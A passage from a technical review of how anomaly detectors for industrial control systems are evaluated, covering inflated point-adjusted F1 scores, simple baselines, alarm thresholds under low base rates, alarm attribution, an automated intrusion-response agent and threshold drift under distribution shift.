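recall = 11,921 / 12,000 ≈ 0.99

precision = 11,921 / (11,921 + 880) ≈ 0.93

F1 = 2 × 0.931 × 0.993 / (0.931 + 0.993) ≈ 0.96

The effect depends on how long the attacks last. If each lasted only ten samples, the same detector would hit about 10% of them and its adjusted F1 would be 0.16. In SWaT the average attack lasts 1,560 samples, according to Boggia and colleagues, so almost any detector will hit most attacks by chance.

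In 2022, Kim, Choi and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, derived this result mathematically and confirmed it on real datasets. They compared seven published detectors with random scores, an untrained neural network, and a score that simply measures how large the scaled readings are. Part of their comparison:

| Detector | SWaT F1, adjusted | SWaT F1, unadjusted | WADI F1, adjusted | WADI F1, unadjusted |
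|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.969 | 0.216 | 0.965 | 0.109 |
| GDN | 0.935 | 0.81 | 0.855 | 0.57 |
| OmniAnomaly | 0.866 | 0.782 | 0.417 | 0.223 |
| USAD | 0.846 | 0.791 | 0.429 | 0.232 |
| Untrained network | 0.869 | 0.789 | 0.695 | 0.331 |
| Size of the readings | 0.873 | 0.781 | 0.694 | 0.353 |

After adjustment, random anomaly scores beat all seven published detectors on SWaT, WADI and two of the three other datasets. The exception was a set of server recordings with short anomalies. A high adjusted score also doesn't imply a high unadjusted one. On SWaT, the correlation between the two was −0.59, though only a handful of methods had both scores.

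The random scores' unadjusted F1 of 0.216 is higher than the 0.02 in the worked example because Kim and colleagues used the best threshold for each method. For random scores, the best threshold flags nearly every sample. Recall is then nearly 1 and precision is about the share of attack samples, 12.3% in SWaT, which gives an F1 of about 0.22. An F1 of 0.2 on SWaT is therefore no evidence that a method can detect attacks.

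Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter version, in which the scorer credits the whole attack only if the detector flagged more than K% of its samples. On SWaT, the average result over all values of K was 0.88 for a trained network and 0.41 for random scores. But papers still use the original rule, usually worded as counting a segment as detected "if any point within it" is. *DARTs* (2025) applies this rule to all its results, including those on SWaT and WADI.

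### Detectors that learn nothing

The last two rows of the table show why a paper needs a simple baseline. Even without point adjustment, OmniAnomaly and USAD scored about the same as an untrained network on SWaT and worse on WADI. An untrained network can detect some attacks because it outputs values close to zero, so its error is roughly the size of the readings, and some attacks push readings to extremes. GDN beat both baselines on four of the five datasets, but none of the other six published detectors beat both on more than one.

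Boggia and colleagues also used the size of the readings as a baseline. On server data it reached an MCC of 0.924, close to the best model's 0.967, so that dataset is a poor test of whether a complex model is worthwhile. On SWaT it scored 0.000. Kim and colleagues had obtained an F1 of 0.781 there with the same idea, but they measured size over windows of 120 samples and chose the threshold using the labels. Unless a baseline uses the same windows and threshold rule as the detector, comparing them is meaningless, whichever scores higher.

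Baselines help outside process data too. Guerra and colleagues used logs from ordinary computers to compare detectors with a plain list of the program names and file paths seen in training. Their own neural model had a clear advantage over simpler methods on only one of their four main datasets, where the logs were more complete and varied.

Researchers can also build the baseline into the score. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes a standard correction for chance:

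corrected score = (score − random score) / (perfect score − random score)

Rescaling F1 so that the baseline scores 0 and a perfect detector scores 1 lowers GDN's unadjusted F1 on SWaT from 0.81 to (0.81 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216) ≈ 0.76. Its adjusted F1 of 0.935 becomes negative because random scores got a higher adjusted F1.

### Counting samples, attacks and delays

*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) describes a good argument for point adjustment. Once a detector flags one moment of an anomaly, a human operator can examine the period and find the rest. An operator who learns at 10:05 that someone is falsifying a tank's level doesn't need 499 more alarms. But point adjustment counts that one caught attack as 500 successes and a false alarm as only one failure, even though each sends an operator to investigate once.

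Counting samples has its own problem, because long attacks dominate the result. Boggia and colleagues count 35 separate stretches of attack data in SWaT, the longest of which covers 35,900 samples, about two thirds of all attack samples. A detector that caught this stretch, missed the other 34 and raised no false alarms would have an F1 of about 0.79. Several detectors in Kim and colleagues' comparison scored about that. We can't tell from their scores which attacks they caught, or whether they caught many.

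Event-level metrics count attacks. *Detect First, Explain Later* (2026), for example, treats consecutive alarms as one event. An attack counts as detected if any event overlaps it, and an event that overlaps no attack is a false alarm. In the worked example, the random detector would catch all or nearly all of the 24 attacks but raise about 870 false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.05. *Navigating the Metric Maze* recommends a composite F-score, which combines recall over attacks with precision over samples, for cases where one warning during an attack is enough. The random detector would score 0.21 on this metric.

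Long alarms can still inflate recall under the overlap rule. Ozbek and colleagues found an event recall of 0.963 for the ProvICS detector that was almost always in alarm. It averaged 1.3 alarms per test, the longest lasting 3.8 hours, and each could overlap many attacks. When they allowed each alarm to count for only one attack, recall fell to 0.123. This stricter rule can be unfair when several labelled actions belong to one continuing intrusion, because a single long alarm may then be the right response. The researchers therefore report it as a deliberately conservative check, along with the share of time spent in alarm.

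Neither rule considers how late the alarm comes. A delay-limited score credits an attack only if the first alarm arrives soon enough. *Contextual and Seasonal LSTMs for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) illustrates this with ten samples, where 1 means an attack or an alarm:

| | Samples | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | |
| Alarms | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 | 0.67 |
| After point adjustment | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 1 | 0.93 |
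| After adjustment with a delay limit | 1 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0.55 |

The detector found the first attack one sample late and the second two samples late. If the maximum allowed delay is one sample, only the first counts as detected. Event recall would be 2 out of 2 with or without that limit.

The limit has to be short to keep random alarms from scoring well. The random detector in the worked example would still score 0.59 with a limit of 60 samples, but only 0.16 with a limit of ten. Researchers often choose the limit to suit the dataset, but a plant can base it on the process. In the earlier tank example, the water overflows after 204 seconds, so the limit should be 204 seconds minus the time an operator needs to close the valve.

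All of these metrics depend on accurate labels. Kampourakis and colleagues note that the physical disturbance may begin before the labelled start of an attack and continue after the labelled end. After one SWaT attack the readings took nearly two hours to settle, and an alarm during that time would count as false. Testers should report such alarms separately.

### A reporting checklist

Kampourakis and colleagues found that only two of the 18 surveys they reviewed fully addressed how to choose thresholds, and none reported a test that processed data as a live system would. A paper or a vendor's test report should include the following:

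1. A time-ordered split. Developers should train on earlier data and test on later data, with no window crossing the boundary, and calculate scaling from the training data alone. If normal and attack data come from separate recordings, they should also compare the attacks with normal data from the attack recording.
2. A frozen threshold. The report should give the rule and the data behind it, and confirm that nobody changed the threshold after seeing test results.
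3. Recall for each attack. A list of every attack, with its length and whether the detector caught it, prevents one ten-hour attack from hiding 34 misses. Sample-level results can accompany the list.
4. False alarms per day of normal operation, counted as separate alarms, along with the share of time spent in alarm.
5. The delay from the start of each attack to the first alarm, next to the time until damage. An average delay leaves out the attacks that the detector missed, so it can improve when a detector stops catching the difficult ones.
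6. A simple baseline. Random alarms at the same rate, the size of the readings, a range check and PCA are all cheap to run. They should get the same data, cleaning, windows and threshold rule as the new detector.
7. Repeated runs. Developers should fix the number of runs in advance and report the average and the spread. Five runs on the same 36 attacks are still a test on 36 attacks, so a small spread between runs says nothing about how the detector would do on others.

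## Setting the alarm threshold and deciding who responds

A threshold that seems strict on a test recording can still give a plant's staff more false alarms than they can handle, because a real plant may go years without an attack.

### One real alarm in 5,300

In 2000, Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, showed that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's performance. The argument rests on Bayes' rule. If b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

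P(attack | alarm) = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

Take a detector that makes one decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the rate at which Blakely compared detectors, it raises about three false alarms a day. Over five years it makes about 5.26 million decisions and raises about 5,260 false alarms. If one attack comes in that time and the detector is certain to catch it, then r = 1, b is 1 in 5.26 million, and

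P(attack | alarm) ≈ 1 / (1 + 5,260) ≈ 0.00019

So about one alarm in 5,300 is real, even with perfect detection. Written as odds, the rule also shows which improvements matter:

odds after the alarm = odds before it × r/f

Here the ratio of recall to false-positive rate (r/f) is 1,000, so an alarm raises the estimated probability of an attack about a thousandfold from a starting value of 1 in 5.26 million. Raising recall from 50% to 100% would only double the odds of an attack given an alarm, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01% would multiply them by ten.

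The calculation assumes that the attack lasts a single 30-second period. An hour-long attack would set off 120 alarms, and about 2% of all alarms would then be real, but staff would still face thousands of false ones. The calculation also counts each false alarm separately. If false alarms came in bursts of ten with a common cause, staff would face about 526 false bursts for each real alarm. The calculation also assumes a constant false-positive rate, which is optimistic. The rate of one attack in five years is a guess, since nobody knows the true rate for a particular plant. At one attack a year, about one alarm in 1,050 would be real.

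For half the alarms to be real, the detector could raise only one false alarm in five years, a false-positive rate of about 0.00002%. A vendor could hardly prove a rate that low, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 15 years of normal operation without a false alarm.

A more practical approach is to start from the number of alarms that staff can investigate. If they can handle one false alarm a week, the false-positive rate can be at most 1 in 20,160 scores, or 0.005%. The developer then sets the threshold so that about this share of scores from separate normal data exceeds it. In a month of data, about four of the 86,400 scores would be above the threshold. Four alarms in a month are compatible with a true rate of one to ten a month, so the developer needs several months of data to set the threshold with any precision.

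The budget may be small because operators already have too many alarms. *Advanced Methods for Alarm Monitoring and Alarm Flood Analysis* (Zhou, 2021) attributes the rapid growth of alarms in process plants partly to how easy they are to add in computerised systems. The resulting nuisance alarms can distract operators.

### Waiting for more evidence

Staff don't have to act on every alarm. For office systems, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses "waiting-time policies" for responding to signals without acting on each one. Detectors can also collect more evidence before they alert anyone.

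The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to require several alarms in a row, as Kravchik and Shabtai did. If false alarms were independent, requiring three in a row would reduce them from 2.9 a day to about one every 950 years. But one harmless disturbance can affect many consecutive readings. If each false alarm had a 50% chance of being followed by another in the next period, the same rule would still produce a false alarm about every three days.

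Requiring three alarms in a row delays detection by at least a minute, because the detector has to make two more decisions after the first alarm. The delay is longer if the detector misses some periods of the attack. With an 80% chance of flagging each period, it takes an average of 4.8 periods, or nearly two and a half minutes, to produce three alarms in a row.

The cumulative sum that GeCo uses also trades a longer delay for fewer false alarms. Suppose the anomaly score averages 0 in normal operation and 1 during an attack, measured in standard deviations, and the allowance is 0.5. If d is the average amount added per period (−0.5 normally, +0.5 under attack) and h is the alarm level, a standard approximation for the average number of periods before an alarm is

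N ≈ (e^(−2da) + 2da − 1) / 2d², where a = h + 1.166

With 30-second periods, this gives:

| Alarm level h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8 hours | 5 minutes |
| 10 | 49 days | 10 minutes |
| 15 | 20 years | 15 minutes |

Each increase in the alarm level adds five minutes of delay but makes false alarms more than a hundred times rarer. These figures assume independent, normally distributed noise. In a real plant, a sensor that slowly drifts out of calibration also adds to the sum every period and would eventually raise an alarm at any practical alarm level.

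A third option is to combine different kinds of evidence, such as network and process data. *Enhanced Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems aided by Machine Learning* (2024) does this, and cites earlier work in which the combination improved detection of attacks on both. If a network detector and a process detector each have a false-positive rate of 0.1% and their errors are independent, both will raise a false alarm in the same period only about five times in five years. But if each independently catches 80% of attacks, requiring both to raise an alarm reduces recall to 64%.

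The two alarms may also come far apart, since an intruder can spend hours on the network before interfering with the process. Accepting a network alarm from any time in the hour before the process alarm raises the false-alarm rate to about one every three days. The combined alarm also can't come before the slower detector responds. The detectors' errors may not be independent, because a maintenance visit can cause both unfamiliar traffic and unusual readings. Adding sources does not guarantee fewer false alarms, as Ozbek and colleagues' combined detector was in alarm for more than 90% of the time outside labelled attacks.

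### What an operator needs from an alarm

For *Adopting AI to Protect Industrial Control Systems*, Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2025) interviewed 18 practitioners who protect these systems. Many struggled with the work that follows detection, especially finding the cause of an alarm. The researchers also identified limited data collection and low trust in vendors' technology as barriers to using AI.

Attribution methods try to name the sensor or actuator behind an alarm. The simplest method ranks signals by residual, on the assumption that the one the attacker manipulated will deviate most. Kravchik and Shabtai had found that this located the source of eight out of ten SWaT attacks. The same team that did the interviews ran a much larger test. Fung, Zeng and Bauer (2024), in *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection*, used 156 manipulations of individual sensors and actuators, 67 of them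 from SWaT and WADI and the rest from a simulated chemical process. For the manipulations that each model detected, they recorded where the right signal came in the ranking:

| Detector | Ranked first | In the top five | In the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear forecaster, one signal at a time | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| PASAD, a statistical method, one signal at a time | 18% | 33% | 47% |
| Convolutional forecaster | 39% | 57% | 68% |
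| GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM | 30% | 63% | 72% |
| LSTM | 24% | 55% | 66% |

Even a perfect method could not score 100% in the first column, because some attacks manipulate several signals and only one can rank first. The highest possible score across the whole collection is about 87%, which is still more than twice the best result.

Rankings often fail because the effects of an attack spread. In one SWaT attack, a false reading from a chemical sensor caused part of the plant to shut down. The sensor's residual was too small to trigger an alarm. The GRU model raised an alarm more than 100 seconds later, when other signals had also moved away from their expected values.

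Fung and colleagues also tried more elaborate methods, which estimate how much each input contributed to the model's error. At the moment of the alarm, these did worse than ranking by residual. They did better with a window of data starting exactly when the attack began. For the convolutional model, a method called LEMNA placed the manipulated signal 11% of the way down the list on average, compared with 25% at the time of the alarm. Nobody knows the start time during a live attack, so this result mainly helps investigators examining the historian's records afterwards.

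The best option for live use was a weighted average of the residual ranking and two of the other methods, computed 25 to 50 seconds after the alarm. Actuators with only a few settings, such as on and off, were still hard to identify.

A list that sometimes omits the right signal may still be useful. Seven practitioners rated hypothetical lists of signals from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful). Lists with error rates close to those of residual ranking scored between 1.3 and 2.1. A list of 20 signals that omitted the right one in 10% of attacks scored 3.1, while a list of five with the same error rate scored 4.1. With only seven participants, the exact scores mean little, but it makes sense that people would prefer the shorter of two equally reliable lists. Some practitioners also complained that false alarms sent them on "wild goose chases" and that alarms lacked context.

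In *Frontline responders*, Asiri, Arunasalam and colleagues (2025) ran surveys after all ten industrial security professionals they had approached for interviews declined, mostly because of confidentiality. Of the 20 people in the second survey, 19 agreed that detection and initial analysis need a human in the loop, and 18 said they often had to judge whether automated alerts were accurate. Only 12 agreed that human analysts notice anomalies that automated systems miss, and four disagreed. People who analyse alerts for a living may overestimate the need for human analysts, but they also described human weaknesses. Repeated alerts made them less attentive, and pressure to keep production going discouraged people from reporting suspicions. Security staff and plant engineers often didn't understand each other's work.

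For the SWaT tank in the earlier example, a useful alarm might read: "Tank 1 level has stayed at 700 mm for 53 seconds. Flow meters indicate it should have risen 26 mm. Possible false level reading. If inflow continues, overflow in about 150 seconds. No maintenance scheduled. Check the level at the tank." An operator can act on this without understanding the model or deciding whether the cause is an attacker or a broken sensor. If attribution had to wait 50 seconds, holding the alarm for it would leave the operator only about 100 seconds, so the system should send the basic warning first and add the attribution results later.

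### When an automatic response is worth it

Acting on an alarm pays off on average if

p × L > c

where p is the probability that the alarm is real, L is the loss that the action would prevent, and c is the cost of the action. In the earlier example, p is about 1 in 5,261. Sending someone to check, at a cost of $50, is worthwhile if an attack would cost more than about $263,000. Shutting down the process, at a cost of $10,000, is worthwhile only if the attack would cost more than about $53 million. If the check raises the probability of an attack to 20%, the shutdown becomes worthwhile at $50,000.

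This is the main argument for advisory alarms, which leave the decision to a person. An automatic response is easier to justify when it causes little disruption and staff can quickly reverse it, such as blocking a new connection from the office network. It is also easier to justify when damage would come before anyone could react. Even then, machine learning may not be the best tool. A float switch that closes the tank's inlet valve at a high level, without going through the PLC, would prevent the overflow whatever the cause.

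Plant staff also need a say in which actions the system may take. Experts interviewed in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) want them to have a more central role in decisions about AI, because interrupting a physical process has consequences.

### An agent that resets equipment

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) describes a software agent trained to respond to intrusions without human approval. At KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Le and Stadler built a software replica of an industrial network with two operator-screen computers, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to tamper with the tanks.

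Every 30 seconds, the agent receives six packet counts from different parts of the network. It can do nothing, reset one of the three computers, reset one of the two tank processes, or reset everything. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its login credentials and network address, which can briefly interrupt production.

The researchers assigned a penalty to each outcome. A tampered tank adds 10 points per period. A computer adds 0.2 once the attacker has scanned it, 1.5 after a break-in, and 3.5 once the attacker has learned how to control the PLCs from it. Resetting a computer adds 2 and resetting a tank process adds 3. The agent learns by trial and error to minimise the total over 100 periods, or 50 minutes.

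Packet counts do not directly reveal how far the attacker has got, so the most successful version of the agent keeps a probability for each possible state of the network. It updates these with Bayes' rule:

new P(s) ∝ P(counts | s) × Σ P(s | s′, last action) × old P(s′)

Here s is a possible current state, and the sum runs over every possible previous state s′. The agent approximates the calculation with 500 sampled states.

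The researchers derived P(counts | s) from the 14 days of traffic, recording 40,000 periods while running attacks on the replica. They estimated that covering all 52,500 combinations of state and defensive action would take about 100 million periods, so they used a simpler model in which the counts depend only on the attacker's latest action. The agent then practised for about an hour on a laptop processor in a faster simulation built from this model.

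On the replica, Le and Stadler tested the agent against three attacker strategies: one that heads straight for the tanks, one that explores first, and one that avoids recently reset equipment. The agent's costs were close to those of an agent that received the true state of the network. Two versions that used recent packet counts directly did worse. In the simulation, the agent also beat a simple rule that resets equipment when the expected cost of leaving it alone passes a threshold. They do not report how that rule performed on the replica.

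The results show that packet counts can contain enough information to guide a response in this small network. Every test episode included an attacker, so we cannot tell whether the agent would leave a plant alone when it is not under attack. Le and Stadler do not report how often the agent resets processes unnecessarily during normal operation, which a plant owner would need to know first. If it wrongly reset a process in 0.1% of periods, it would interrupt production about three times a day.

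Pogorelec (2026), in *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure*, identifies a related problem. The update uses a model of the attacker's behavior that the agent has in advance, and this model assumes an attacker is present. With the researchers' costs, the benefit of resetting a tank process exceeds its cost within one period if the probability of tampering is above 30%. In the base-rate example, the probability after an alarm was only 0.019%.

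Le and Stadler acknowledge that they did not consider operational safety or test other networks and attack types, and that their model assumes actions take effect immediately. They plan to move to an industrial testbed and add safety constraints. Meanwhile, as Pogorelec suggests, a plant could display the estimated probability that an intruder controls each computer and let staff decide what to do. Estimating this probability would still require a realistic base rate.

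### What the joint guidance asks for

In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary guidance titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The guidance holds humans responsible for physical safety and recommends that owners limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. It gives a firmer warning about large language models, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The guidance does not explicitly ban an agent like Le and Stadler's, but such an agent would need approval steps or tight limits to fit the advice.

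The agencies also ask owners to:

- know what false positives and false negatives to expect, and compare the false positives with the base rate of real events;
- log the AI's inputs, outputs and decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines;
- train staff to check its output against other sensors or their own senses, and to keep their manual skills;
- test it on non-production equipment before using it in the plant;
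- send data out of the OT network to the AI, without giving the AI permanent access inward.

Owners should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Their safety procedures and incident plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. Bypassing or replacing the AI is fairly simple if it is a detector that only reads copies of the data, because the process can continue without it. It is harder if the system changes credentials and network addresses, because staff must be able to restore communication between the machines after a bad reset.

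The guidance leaves the thresholds to each owner. For the detector with 2.9 false alarms a day, a reasonable trigger might be ten alarms in one day. If false alarms were independent, they would reach that number only about once every three years, so a day with ten alarms would suggest a real incident or a detector that no longer fits the plant. Staff should investigate before switching the detector off. Otherwise, an attacker could trick them into disabling it by setting off ten false alarms.

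## Checking whether a detector survives a change of conditions

Developers set a detector's threshold from past data, so the threshold remains suitable only while new data resembles the old. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can occur when the plant changes over time, when the detector is moved to another plant or network, or when a new attacker appears.

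### How a learned threshold goes wrong

Within one plant, pumps wear, filters clog and operators change setpoints. Normal readings then drift from the model's predictions and get higher anomaly scores, so false alarms increase. A plant can also have several normal modes of operation. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) describes several such modes in the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant long used as a standard test for detectors. A detector trained in one mode will not necessarily work in another.

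Even a small drift in sensor residuals can cause many false alarms. Suppose a detector sums the squared residuals of 50 independent sensors, with each residual measured in standard deviations. In training, the total exceeds 76.2 in 1% of samples, so the developer sets the threshold there. If every sensor's average residual later moves by half a standard deviation, about 13% of normal samples will exceed the threshold. If it moves by a full standard deviation, about 92% will. An engineer watching a single sensor might not notice either change.

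Moving a detector to another plant or network changes the sensors, the noise and the traffic. The old alarm threshold is then of little use, and the model may rely on relationships that don't exist at the new site. Retraining on the new site's normal data can restore a reasonable false-alarm rate, but attacks that stood out at the first site may be harder to detect there.

A new attacker does not change the normal data, so the false-alarm rate stays the same and staff have no sign that recall has fallen. Kus and colleagues saw this on the gas pipeline, where classifiers missed most packets of some unfamiliar attacks but their precision hardly changed.

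### Thresholds that failed within days

Shi and colleagues compared GeCo, which searches for equations, with four neural detectors (GDN, FuSAGNet, TranAD and NSIBF), using saved residuals from each. They set each detector's threshold so that 1% of normal training samples exceeded it. On later normal data from SWaT, the neural detectors flagged 78% to 80% of samples, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. SWaT's four test days directly follow its seven training days, so the neural detectors' thresholds failed within four days of the end of training.

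The researchers did not identify the physical cause. GeCo may have been more stable because an equation balancing a tank's inflow and outflow still holds when the plant runs at a different rate, whereas a neural model can also learn the plant's usual rate.

AUC does not show this failure. Three of the four neural detectors had AUCs between 0.81 and 0.85 on the same data, because attack samples still scored higher than normal ones even though the normal scores had risen. These detectors ranked the samples well but used thresholds that were far too low.

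### A check that needs no attack labels

A plant owner needs to notice such a change without knowing which samples are attacks. Shi and colleagues propose a check based on e_t, which is half the squared Mahalanobis distance of the residuals at time t, using the mean and covariance of the residuals in normal training data. With p residuals, e_t averages p/2 as long as the data still behaves as it did in training. The researchers cut the new recording into one-hour blocks, take the median of e_t in each block, divide it by p/2, and then take the median over all blocks:

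D = median over blocks of [median of e_t in the block / (p/2)]

With 50 residuals, for example, p/2 is 25, so if the typical hour has a median of 100, D is 4. A brief attack hardly affects a median, so a high D indicates a lasting change. The advice is for the owner to keep the old mean and covariance if D is below 3, and to investigate an update if it is above 10. Between 3 and 10, the check is inconclusive.

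On HAI, D was about 1 or lower for all five detectors. On SWaT, it was 0.18 for GeCo and between 62.5 and 8,710 for the others. On WADI, it exceeded 20 million for three of the neural detectors. No value of D fell between the boundaries of 3 and 10, and any other boundaries between 1.94 and 62.5 would have led to the same decisions. The choice of 3 and 10 is therefore almost untested.

D can also miss changes that matter, because it describes typical samples and the threshold depends on the highest-scoring 1% or less. GDN on HAI had a D of 0.895, which suggests no problem, but in a separate test of the same detector and dataset, a threshold meant to flag 0.5% of normal samples flagged 2.2%.

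### What an update can teach a detector

The obvious remedy is to keep refitting the mean and covariance to recent data. Shi and colleagues' system refits them every hour, using a 12-hour window that ends an hour before the current block. It skips a refit if more than 20% of the previous hour's samples exceeded an alarm level, but it can skip at most 24 in a row. Without that limit, a real change in the plant could set off alarms and block updates indefinitely. However, the limit also allows data from any attack that lasts longer than a day into the refit.

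Updating a detector during an attack can teach it to treat the attack as normal. SWaT's longest attack lasts about ten hours and can fill five-sixths of a 12-hour window. When the researchers updated GeCo on SWaT, its AUC fell from 0.887 to 0.518, close to guessing. The guard made no difference, perhaps because too few samples exceeded its alarm level. The guard improved FuSAGNet, whose AUC was 0.848 without updates, 0.709 with unguarded updates and 0.920 with guarded ones.

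The researchers also tried updating only the threshold, setting it at the 99th percentile of scores from the previous 12-hour window. The table gives the percentage of SWaT attack samples that each detector caught, followed by the percentage of normal samples it flagged:

| Detector | Original threshold | New threshold only | Guarded update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDN | 93 / 80 | 16 / 10 | 35 / 1.3 |
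| FuSAGNet | 95 / 79 | 20 / 2.0 | 71 / 1.4 |
| TranAD | 93 / 78 | 1 / 2.2 | 7 / 2.1 |
| NSIBF | 94 / 80 | 71 / 3.3 | 40 / 4.7 |
| GeCo | 69 / 1.3 | 16 / 0.7 | 5 / 1.2 |

Changing only the threshold worked better for NSIBF than the full update. FuSAGNet needed the full update, and GeCo worked best unchanged. Detectors at the same plant can therefore need different treatment.

Shi and colleagues then compared three policies across all 15 combinations of detector and dataset:

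| Policy | Mean AUC, all 15 | Mean AUC without GDN |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always use guarded updates | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update only where D is above 10 | 0.809 | 0.805 |

The second column leaves out the three GDN cases because the researchers had used them to choose the boundaries. All eight combinations with a low D got worse when updated. Of the seven with a high D, four improved and the other three, all on SWaT, changed little or got slightly worse.

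The case for selective updating is weaker than it looks from the averages. Nearly all of the gain over never updating came from three detectors on the WADI dataset. Kravchik and Shabtai had removed twelve unstable sensors from that dataset, so better data cleaning might have achieved much of the gain. The researchers who tested selective updating also calculated D from the whole test recording, including data that would not yet be available to a live system.

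The check worked poorly on short production runs. *NoBOOM* is a collection of real chemical-process data, some of it from a working BASF plant. On its batch-distillation recordings, Shi and colleagues' check recommended 17 updates, of which five improved detection, eight made it worse and four made little difference. These recordings contain process faults rather than attacks, and the researchers used much shorter windows, so several things could explain the failure.

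Retraining the model itself can also worsen detection, even if the model gets better at predicting normal data. On HAI, the researchers adjusted GDN so that its error in predicting normal data fell by 27%. Recall at a 1% false-positive rate then fell from 0.67 to 0.50 when they refitted the mean and covariance to the adjusted model, but rose to 0.72 when they kept the old ones. Developers therefore need to test the whole detector again after any change.

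### From a simulator to a sodium loop

Blakely asked whether results from a simulator hold at a real facility. The simulator was the Tennessee Eastman process, which has 53 data channels, and the facility was a test loop that circulates liquid sodium and has 143 channels. Blakely retrained all 11 detectors for each system, so this tested whether a method works on both, which is easier than moving a trained model from one to the other.

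The disturbances were generated by the same procedures at both sites and scaled to each channel's usual range. The table shows the share of disturbed samples detected at the second of four severity levels, with a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%. Each value is for the best detector in its family.

| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Classical, real loop | Neural, simulator | Neural, real loop |
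|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small setpoint changes like an operator's | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Control loop pushed towards instability | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Related readings shifted together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Sensors made noisier and less precise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Slow sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.01 |
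| Replay of earlier readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Classical detection kept five of its six perfect results. The sixth, for flow oscillation, fell almost to zero, and Blakely does not explain why. Neural detection collapsed, even for the drift it had fully detected in the simulator.

No family of detectors caught replay attacks at either site. The attacker feeds in real readings from an earlier period, so each value is realistic and consistent with the others. Operators could look for replay directly by searching the archive for stretches of sensor noise that repeat exactly, but this would not work for signals with only a few possible values.

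The two sites run different processes, and one is simulated while the other is real, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop. The test period lay inside the training period, so the results do not show how well a detector keeps working after its training period. This overlap could also affect neural and classical detectors differently, because flexible models fit their training data more closely. Blakely did not tune the neural models' settings, and comparing the best of four classical detectors with the best of two neural ones favours the classical family.

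The sodium loop was also unusually steady. Blakely's software labelled 96.4% of the segments in the loop's record as steady operation, and none as a start-up or shutdown. Blakely thinks neural detectors might do better at a plant that often changes its operating state, but did not test this.

### Thirty methods on a distillation plant

Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, found a similar drop but the opposite ranking. They tested 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the same simulated process and on three datasets from a small distillation plant in Germany. The average F1 was 0.859 on the simulator and 0.532 on the real plant, where no method exceeded 0.718 on any dataset. The best deep-learning score on each real dataset averaged 0.624, compared with 0.562 for the best classical score.

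Hartung and colleagues' results may differ from Blakely's as much because of study design as because of the plants. Hartung and colleagues tuned each method's settings and gave it up to 24 hours of computing time. They also tested 26 deep methods and only four classical ones, which gave deep methods more chances to do well and reversed the imbalance in Blakely's study. Their anomalies were process faults such as clogging and overheating, and they did not compare methods at a fixed false-alarm rate. Neither study settles whether neural detectors are better at detecting attacks on real plants.

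Hartung and colleagues give three reasons for the drop. Faults in the real plant developed gradually, while the simulator's appeared as sudden steps. The plant's controllers also compensated for faults, so the controlled readings stayed near their targets and the faults showed up in valve positions and heating power instead. The plant's sensors were also five to 20 times noisier than the simulated ones.

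In the test data from the butanol and water runs on the real plant, 41% of samples were anomalous, so a detector that was always in alarm would have an ordinary F1 of 0.58. The average method scored 0.538, lower than this baseline. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues scored the methods with a version of F1 that measures overlap between periods and penalises very long alarms.

The simulator can be too easy a test. Hartung and colleagues cite work in which an untrained neural network reached an F1 above 0.93 on it. *Deep Anomaly Detection on Tennessee Eastman Process Data* (2023), an earlier benchmark that used only the simulator, recommended methods that reconstruct their input, but on the distillation plant the best method varied from dataset to dataset.

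### Other networks and other cars

Hakim and colleagues ran a harder test by applying trained models to data from new networks without retraining them. The four small classifiers that had reached an F1 of about 0.97 on Edge-IIoTset scored between 0.18 and 0.28 on Gotham, a dataset from 104 connected devices. They scored between 0.09 and 0.13 on WUSTL-IIoT, a dataset from an industrial testbed.

Those scores are close to what a detector would get by flagging all traffic as attacks. Attacks make up 7.3% of the WUSTL-IIoT sample, so flagging everything gives an F1 of 0.136, slightly above the best classifier's 0.134. That classifier, a decision tree, caught 98% of the attacks, but its precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 99% of normal traffic. On Gotham, where flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.19, only two of the four models did clearly better.

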